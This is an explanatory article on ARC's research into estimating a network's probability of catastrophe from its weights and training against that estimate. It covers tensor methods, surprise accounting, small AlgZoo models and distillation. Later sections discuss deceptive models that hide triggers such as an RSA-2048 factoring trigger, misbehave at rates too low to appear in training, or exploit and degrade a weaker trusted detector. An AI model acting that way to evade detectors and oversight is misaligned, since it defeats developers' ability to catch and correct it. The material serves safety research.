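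The trouble is that the KL divergence gives the algorithm little reason to add it. Leaving out the 21st feature makes the probability of all 20 being active wrong by a factor of $10^{34}$, but it increases the divergence by only about

$$10^{-6} \times \ln\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-40}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Estimating the rate of one ordinary feature at 11% when it is 10% adds more than six times as much to the divergence. The divergence is an average over typical activations, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features will use them on common patterns. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about catastrophes and almost useless for describing ordinary inputs.

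ARC would like to replace the KL divergence with a loss that is more sensitive to whatever affects the probability of catastrophe, and calls defining one a major open question. This is hard partly because a feature's importance depends on what the later layers do with it. The half-space algorithm could choose what to keep because it knew the distribution of the remaining half-spaces, but after training, a network's later layers are no longer a typical draw from any known distribution.

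### Networks with a trained second layer

ARC has made more mathematical progress on a network in which training changes only one layer. The network has $n_0$ inputs and a very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ units, whose incoming weights $w_i$ are random and stay fixed. Training chooses the second-layer weights $v_i$. Before the final activation function, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} v_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x).$$

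An estimator given the mean, variance and higher cumulants of $f$ could calculate the average output of the whole network. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to find these cumulants, because for some choices of $v$ the largest are not the low-order ones.

Here the explanation $\pi$ is a Hermite expansion of $f$ in all its inputs at once. The degree-1 coefficients form a list of $n_0$ numbers, the degree-2 coefficients an $n_0 \times n_0$ matrix, and the degree-$d$ coefficients a table with $d$ dimensions, called a tensor. Each cumulant of $f$ is a sum of contractions of these tensors. Contracting tensors means multiplying entries that share an index and adding up the results, as in matrix multiplication. A tensor network is a diagram of which tensors share which indices.

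Suppose training has chosen $v$ so that $f(x) = x_1x_2$. The only nonzero coefficients are then $A_{12} = A_{21} = 1$ in the degree-2 matrix $A$. Writing $\mathrm{tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the cumulants are

$$\kappa_2 = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2) = 1, \qquad \kappa_3 = \mathrm{tr}(A^3) = 0, \qquad \kappa_4 = 3\,\mathrm{tr}(A^4) = 6.$$

So $A$ contains the information that was missing from the estimate of $10^{-9}$.

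The tensors that the estimator needs fit into $\pi$ as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ is smaller than $n_1$. With 10 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, for example, a degree-4 tensor has 10,000 entries, which fits because $\pi$ can be about as long as the list of 100,000 trained weights. ARC also believes it can learn the tensors in parallel with training. This seems reasonable because each tensor depends linearly on $v$, so a change in $v$ directly determines the change in the tensor.

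Adding up the contractions is the unsolved part. A general $f$ has coefficients of every degree, so the sum has infinitely many terms. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise it needs a faster way to contract the tensor networks and a way to skip those that contribute almost nothing. ARC proposes that a tensor network can matter only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which is roughly the most that the tensor can amplify a vector. The algorithm can then abandon a network if a tensor with a small norm appears partway through the calculation.

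In November 2025, ARC reported substantial partial progress on this sum. Even a complete solution would cover only networks with one trained layer, a very wide hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. ARC also warned that the algorithm might be so complicated that it runs slower than sampling in practice. A similar open problem is how to estimate the intersection of half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

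### Compressing the weights

An explanation could also be a shorter description of the weights. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured component that training selected plus a random component, much as Tao has done for the primes. ARC's more general idea is for $\pi$ to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like an ordinary random draw. The estimator could then go back to treating the weights as random, but drawn from this distribution.

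The earlier network that computes $W^{\top}Wx$ shows how this might help. Each of its two weight matrices looks random on its own. The pair would be extremely unlikely if the matrices were drawn independently, but it is typical if one random matrix is drawn and then transposed to give the other, and that description is half as long. An estimator built for the tied distribution would predict the correct output variance of 2, whereas mean propagation gives 1.

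If an estimator rarely fails badly, the weights on which it does can be compressed. Suppose it fails badly on only one in $2^{40}$ possible settings of the weights. We could number the settings on which it fails and identify any one of them by its number, which is 40 bits shorter than the weights. However, turning the number back into weights might require searching through every possible network, which would make this compression useless in practice.

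ARC therefore asks for the advice $\pi$ to be an efficient compression of the network, meaning a much shorter program that can rebuild the weights in time proportional to their length. The plan would be to find an estimator that needs no advice on anything without an efficient compression. Given a structured network, the estimator would check that $\pi$ is an efficient compression of it and then analyse $\pi$ instead. The plan rests on the hope that a method that works on average over random weights will also work on every network without an efficient compression, which nobody has proved. ARC also doesn't know whether an algorithm could find the compression as quickly as training finds the weights.

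Winer, in ARC's 2026 overview, connects this to sophistication, a measure of how long a description must be to capture a string's structure but not its random details. A random string is hard to compress but has almost no sophistication, because "it's random" describes everything important about it. Winer's example of a structured network is AlphaZero, which learned board games without training data. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the training. A longer program might produce them faster. Winer suggests the advice could be a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

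ARC raises an objection to its own proposal. A network might begin by computing a one-way function of its weights, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, someone could try about a trillion strings until they find one whose SHA-256 output starts with 40 zeros, then store that string in a network that uses the output as the weights of its later layers. The stored string looks random, and no fast program is likely to compress it, but the later layers' weights have an obvious pattern. ARC suggests that in such cases $\pi$ should compress the output of the one-way function instead. An estimator that checks only whether the stored weights are compressible therefore isn't enough, because structure can first appear partway through the computation.

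### Two yardsticks for an explanation

So far, ARC's best results on fully trained networks come from analysing very small ones by hand. *AlgZoo* contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in four families, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC treats an estimate of a model's accuracy as an explanation of the model if the estimate follows from the weights, and judges the explanation's quality by two measures.

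The more practical measure is squared error for a given amount of computation, which allows a direct comparison with sampling. An estimate for one model could be close by luck, so the researchers add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then average the squared error over many noisy copies. Sampling is a demanding baseline. If a model that chooses among ten positions has a true accuracy of 95.3%, guessing 10% without any analysis gives a squared error 16 times the expected squared error from running the model on a single random input.

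The other yardstick, surprise accounting, measures how much of a model's behaviour an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads is worth 1 bit. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

The explanation itself adds surprise whenever it relies on a fact about the network that could have been otherwise, so it cannot succeed just by listing everything the network does.

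The Alignment Research Center illustrates the count with a Boolean circuit that has eight inputs and always outputs 1. With no explanation, the output on each of the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, or 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been AND. An OR gate outputs 1 on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(4/3)$, about 106 bits.

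The circuit has two halves with the same layout. Comparing the positions of their NOT gates takes 15 yes-or-no observations and shows that the halves tend to disagree. Comparing their AND and OR gates takes another 7 and shows that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. Together, these patterns imply that one half is the exact negation of the other. For any input, one of them outputs 1, so the final OR gate must output 1 and no surprise remains.

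| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the total by itself, but it makes the last step possible. A search that kept only changes with an immediate benefit might stop too early.

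For a trained model, the target for total surprise is the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. If an explanation's total surprise is no higher than that, there is no reason to expect a better one, and ARC calls this a full understanding. By this standard, even a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

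### Finding the second-largest number

The *AlgZoo* models that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of $n$ numbers and try to identify the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks with $d$ hidden units. The hidden state starts at zero and changes with each number $x_t$ according to

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big),$$

and a matrix $W^{oh}$ converts the last state into one logit for each position. The task is to estimate how often the highest logit is in the right place when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

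| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Best published estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Doesn't match sampling |

With two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller one. The difference between the 10-parameter model's logits is a linear function of the inputs, $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, within each of six wedges around the origin, with different positive values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in each wedge. In four of the wedges, the larger coefficient is always the one that gives the right answer. The line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes, runs through the other two. There the coefficients are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, which tilts the model's dividing line away from the correct one by half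 that amount in radians. The inputs between the two lines make up a fraction

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the total, very close to the measured error rate. This took only a handful of arithmetic operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all 10 parameters and whether each of the four entries of $W^{hh}$ is larger than 1 in absolute value adds 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in four wedges adds 4, and the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two adds 11 each. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand, in which the two hidden units end with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$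 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$.

This wedge-by-wedge method doesn't extend to deep networks, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Checking them all would soon take longer than sampling and use more bits of surprise than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter model, the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar pieces together. They produced two estimates, using different amounts of computation, and could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this model, but they learned enough to hand-build a version that is 99.99% accurate.

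The largest trained network for which ARC has reported a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling therefore has 32 parameters. The list-maximum transformer described earlier is larger, but ARC compared its estimate for that model with proved bounds, not with sampling.

The 432-parameter model is partly understood. Two of its 16 hidden units track the largest number so far. Three others compute similar maxima minus the latest number, and two of these leave out one recent number. Leaving a number out is useful because if it was the largest, the maximum drops to the second largest. A hand-built model that uses this idea for all ten positions has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate, better than the trained model.

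But most of the other 11 units have dense connections that the researchers couldn't match to anything in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the researchers haven't accounted for the resulting errors, which grow as the units become more complex. So they can't work out how often this particular network will fail just from knowing a good algorithm for the task. ARC expects that a competitive estimate would have to combine this kind of feature analysis with symmetries, mostly through an automatic procedure. In August 2026, Christiano wrote in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would still be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

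## Training a model against the estimated risk

ARC wants to explain trained networks partly so that developers can use the resulting estimates during training. They would include the estimated probability of catastrophe in the loss, the number that training reduces. Paul Christiano's reason, given in *Returning to ARC*, is that a model penalised for the bad behaviour developers observe may learn only to avoid the penalty. With an estimate from the weights, developers could also penalise what the model would do in situations that never came up in training.

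### An attacker that chooses distributions

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the scheme with covariance propagation, which treats each layer's activations as jointly Gaussian. An attacker tries to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and training tries to lower it:

1. Attach the catastrophe detector $C$ to the model $M$, so that together they form one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe.
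2. Choose the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a Gaussian input distribution so that the estimate is as high as possible.
3. Adjust the weights of $M$ to lower the estimate, while keeping the ordinary loss low.
4. Go back to step 2, because a different distribution may now be the worst one.

If $\Sigma$ is zero, the distribution contains a single input, the estimate is $C(M(\mu))$, and the procedure is ordinary adversarial training. With a larger $\Sigma$, the attacker only has to find a region of inputs in which the estimator assigns failure some probability. Researchers call this general idea relaxed adversarial training, because the attacker doesn't have to find a specific input that fails.

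A related method, latent adversarial training, perturbs a model's activations instead of its inputs. Wu and Hilton note that it can also work when bad inputs are hard to find.

### A training signal before the first failure

Minimising an estimated probability of failure generalises adversarial training. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate is a weighted count of sampled inputs that fail. If none fails, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to correct. Wu and Hilton point out that activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so lowering its estimates could be a new way to make failures rarer.

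Suppose the detector fires when a roughly Gaussian score is more than six standard deviations above its mean, which has an estimated probability of one in a billion. Lowering the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation nearly halves the estimate, and narrowing the spread by 1% cuts it by almost a third. Gradient descent can find both changes even if no score has ever come near the threshold, because it needs only an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights.

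The effect on training is easiest to see with a very costly event. Suppose the event adds $10^9$ to the loss whenever it happens, training uses 10 million inputs, and there are two models to choose between:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the event | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-11}$ |
| True expected loss | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| Measured loss if the event never appears | 0.50 | 0.52 |
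| Loss if the estimated probability is ten times too low | 0.60 | 0.521 |

Model B is much better, but there is a 99% chance that model A never triggers the event during training, in which case A looks slightly better. In the other 1% of training runs, the event usually happens once and adds 100 to the average loss, a hundred times its true contribution. Sampling is therefore right on average but misleading in nearly every run. An estimator that underestimates the probability for both models by the same factor still ranks B as better, as long as that factor is less than about 50. An estimator that missed a common cause, and therefore put the probability at $10^{-40}$, would be no better than sampling.

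Wu and colleagues call this approach mechanistic training and expect it to produce models that generalise very differently from those trained on samples. The Alignment Research Center adds that such a model might perform worse in other ways because it uses some of its capacity to avoid the dangerous event, as with model B, whose ordinary loss is 0.02 higher.

Sampling methods can also concentrate on bad outcomes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes RePULSe, which adds a second term to the usual reinforcement-learning loss. During training, RePULSe adapts how it generates low-reward outputs, and the added term makes the model less likely to produce them. The method works on whole replies, but it still needs actual examples of bad outputs.

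### Mechanistic distillation

The only demonstration of mechanistic training with ARC's 2026 algorithm is small and doesn't involve a rare event. Wu and colleagues used distillation, which means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher had random weights and hidden layers of width 16, and the student had hidden layers of width 8. Both were ReLU networks with four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the squared difference between their outputs, averaged over Gaussian inputs.

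To estimate the loss without samples, the researchers treated the two networks as a single wider one that receives each input twice. Covariance propagation then gives the means, variances and covariances of all the outputs. If $A$ is one of the teacher's outputs and $B$ is the student's matching output, then

$$E[(A-B)^2] = (E[A]-E[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B].$$

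The researchers trained the student with 256 steps of gradient descent on this estimate. For comparison, they trained another student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about the same computation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Both students learned to imitate the teacher to some extent, but training on the estimate (mechanistic distillation) was slightly less efficient than training on random inputs.

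Wu and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that their algorithms have good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The other is that the two methods make different kinds of error. A loss measured on random samples is noisy but right on average, so the errors at different steps tend to cancel. Over 256 steps with independent noise, the error in the average is about a sixteenth of the error at one step. The mechanistic estimate has no noise but is biased, and this bias can push the student in the same wrong direction at every step.

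A one-unit example shows how a bias can do this. Suppose the teacher computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from a standard Gaussian $x$, and the student computes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with only $v$ trained. The true loss is zero at $v = 1$. But covariance propagation uses only the first term of the covariance series, so it estimates the covariance of the two ReLU units as 0.25 instead of 0.341. The estimated loss is therefore 0.18 at $v = 1$ and lowest at $v \approx 0.82$, so the student's output stays 18% too small however long it trains. The approximation is worst when two units are strongly correlated, as the student's and teacher's units are when the student imitates the teacher well.

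Training on propagated statistics predates this experiment. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues trained small models in a similar way in 2022, including on handwritten digits. Neither study tested whether such training makes rare failures less frequent.

### Training towards the estimator's mistakes

A measure often stops being reliable once someone optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Matolcsi warns that training against an estimator would cause this problem unless the estimator were very reliable.

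The earlier examples of missed correlations suggest how training could lower the estimated risk much more than the true risk, though no experiment has tested this. Suppose a model can cause a catastrophe in two ways, each with probability $10^{-6}$. The estimator estimates the first probability correctly. The second way depends on 20 features with a common cause, but the estimator misses their correlation and puts the probability at $10^{-40}$. Training that reduces the first probability to $10^{-12}$ lowers the estimate a millionfold but only halves the true risk. The true risk could even rise if the same training makes the second way more likely.

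Simply selecting the model with the lowest estimate can have a similar effect. Imagine 1,000 candidate models that are all equally dangerous, with estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The model with the lowest estimate will usually look more than 1,000 times safer than it is. The attacker, by contrast, looks for distributions on which the estimate is high, so it tends to find overestimates. It might settle on a danger that can't occur, such as the firing of the unit in the earlier counterexample, which never fires but has an estimated 2.3% chance of doing so, and training would then waste effort on removing that danger.

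A guaranteed upper bound on the risk would not have this weakness, because it stays valid however hard training pushes it down. Research on certified robustness uses such bounds. Interval propagation, for example, calculates a range that each activation can never leave. In the forum discussion of ARC's proposal, a critic asked why ARC's similar-looking method should do better, given how loose those guarantees tend to be. An ARC researcher replied that the ranges widen quickly because they must allow for the worst case, whereas ARC wants only a best guess. A best guess should be more realistic, but it gives up the protection against Goodhart's law. The researcher acknowledged that it is hard to know whether such estimates are reasonable at all, especially when developers train a model against them.

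ARC's plan therefore calls for an "adversarially robust" estimator. Matolcsi thinks a less ambitious version could be useful sooner. If developers only try to minimize the estimate and don't treat it as a real probability, much simpler tools might still improve on adversarial training when triggers are very rare or a scheming model has hidden them.

### A detector that misses or misfires

The estimate can be accurate and still useless if the detector is bad. The Alignment Research Center suggests that the weaker, trusted model serving as the detector could run its own experiments on a proposed action and flag any part it doesn't understand.

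A more capable model might still find a catastrophic action that the detector doesn't recognise. ARC argues that this is tolerable if the detector has even a small chance of recognising each such action. In the forum discussion, an ARC researcher said the chance needed was perhaps one in a million. But if the detector has no chance of recognising some action, a deceptive model that can predict this can take that action and still look benign.

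Training could make this worse. If catastrophes have probability $p$ and the detector recognises a fraction $c$ of them, the estimate is at best $p \times c$. Training can lower this product a thousandfold by making catastrophes a thousand times rarer or by reducing the fraction the detector recognises by the same factor. ARC's researcher agreed with a critic that the detector must also be reasonably robust to optimisation.

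The Alignment Research Center hopes that training a model to reduce detectable harm will also reduce harm that goes undetected. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond with cameras and other sensors. Even a skilled thief who tampers with the sensors might get caught once in a trillion attempts. Training the AI to lower the probability of detectable tampering could therefore teach it to protect the sensors, even if nobody has an example of sophisticated tampering to train on.

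The detector might also raise false alarms on some harmless actions, just as image classifiers can misclassify slightly altered pictures. Suppose a deceptive model takes a catastrophic action once in $10^{12}$ inputs and the detector flags one in a million of those actions, so that it flags catastrophic actions at a rate of $10^{-18}$. If it flags harmless actions at a rate of $10^{-15}$, the deceptive model's total flag rate is only 0.1% higher than a benign model's. To address this, Wu and Hilton propose defining catastrophe so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident.

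ARC has not made detectors a priority, because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail. Its long-term answer is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that looks benign because it is benign from one the model chose in order to look benign. By 2026 this work was mostly on hold. Winer writes in ARC's overview that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

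If the detector is good enough to train against, developers could also use it to monitor the model after release. Forum critics suggested that if the detector ran quickly, such monitoring would solve most of the same problems. ARC replied that monitoring can fail when there is no safe action to fall back on. In an emergency, blocking the model's output could itself be disastrous, so the model needs to be safe beforehand.

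### How wrong the estimate can be

ARC's argument that a crude estimate is enough depends on how much the probability of catastrophe differs between benign and deceptive models. Suppose a benign model would accidentally cause a catastrophe with probability $10^{-40}$, and a deceptive one has the detected rate of $10^{-18}$ from the example above, with no false alarms. Developers who set a cutoff at $10^{-29}$ would classify both models correctly even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of ten billion.

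But missed correlations can cause larger errors. A forum critic described a model that plans to misbehave once someone factors RSA-2048, and that runs many checks that it isn't being fooled. As in the earlier example, an estimator that treated 40 of these checks as independent coin flips would underestimate the risk by a factor of about $10^{12}$, which would put the deceptive model below the cutoff. The critic expects this pattern to be common, since networks often combine many pieces of evidence that have a single cause.

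The same critic gave an example of an overestimate. A model might write fake instructions for a biological weapon in a science-fiction story but never give real ones. An estimator that didn't capture how the model distinguishes the two would indicate a danger that doesn't exist.

The Alignment Research Center notes that a deceptive model could act at random, without a special trigger, at a rate low enough to escape notice in training. At a rate of $10^{-10}$, it would have a 0.1% chance of acting during 10 million training inputs but would act about 100 times in a trillion uses. This case should be easier for an estimator, because it can detect the danger using ordinary training inputs.

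### Inputs that nobody thought to include

Training can lower the risk only on the distributions the attacker considers. The Alignment Research Center suggests broadening them by adding noise to the training data, or by having other AI systems modify real inputs or invent new ones. With enough noise, every possible input, including every catastrophic one, has some probability, but that probability may be minute. The small language models in Wu and Hilton's tests had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so any particular text of 20 random tokens would have a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-94}$. Most catastrophic inputs in such a distribution would also be nothing like the inputs the model receives in use.

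Matolcsi doubts that an attacker could do much better. It's hard to describe a complex distribution that contains only realistic inputs, and even harder to predict that a model might misbehave on it without being able to name an input that would make it do so. For the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, the estimated risk would be so small that training against it would probably change nothing.

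Training could minimise the logarithm of the estimate, so that small probabilities still produce a strong signal. However, each failure mode would then influence training in proportion to its share of the total estimated probability. If ordinary accidents have a probability of $10^{-50}$ and the RSA trigger has a probability of $10^{-308}$, the trigger's share is about $10^{-258}$, so training would almost entirely go towards reducing the probability of accidents.

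The Alignment Research Center answers that developers must understand the future inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the model can predict that it will meet a certain opportunity, the estimate should account for this. Matolcsi objects that this brings back an older unsolved problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it might otherwise conceal. The prediction would be in the model's activations when it plans, and Matolcsi doesn't see how propagating distributions through the network would help extract it.

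### Long reasoning and systems of several models

Nearly all the work on estimating from weights concerns a network that runs once. A modern AI system may run its network thousands of times to produce one answer, and each run adds a token that later runs read. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens, an estimator that works layer by layer must handle a million layers. The detector lengthens the calculation further because ARC wants it to run for longer than the model does.

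Critics in the forum discussion raised several problems with this. The system chooses one word out of thousands at every token, so a small error in a logit can send the rest of the text in a different direction. A good detector should also process warning signs before dismissing them, so an estimator would have to account for reasoning that often looks worrying along the way but always ends in "no catastrophe". Tracking correlations between every pair of layers might also require more computation than training the model did.

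ARC's researcher replied that models don't become less reliable as their reasoning gets longer, so something must keep their errors from building up, and a good estimator would have to account for whatever does this. The estimator would need to track only the correlations that training selected, and could treat the rest as random. The researcher thought that estimates for a single run would already have to handle abstract concepts, and that extending them to long reasoning would require similar methods. This is plausible, but nobody has yet produced such an estimate for a single run of a large trained model.

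As an example of what a useful estimator would have to handle, Matolcsi asks how often ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, will write at least 100 words that end with a particular threat. Matolcsi considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many unlikely stories could lead to that ending. If the model can also search the web, the frequency depends on what it finds.

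For systems that combine several models or use tools such as Python, ARC's researcher suggested estimating what the model expects a tool to return. Some important facts would be spread across the messages between models, but they could affect the result only when one of the models acted on them. The researcher expected this extension to be easy for an estimator that worked in the worst case, but not for one that worked only in typical cases. The researcher also agreed that the whole plan was unlikely to work exactly as hoped, and was open to learning some of the necessary facts from experiments instead of deducing everything from the weights.
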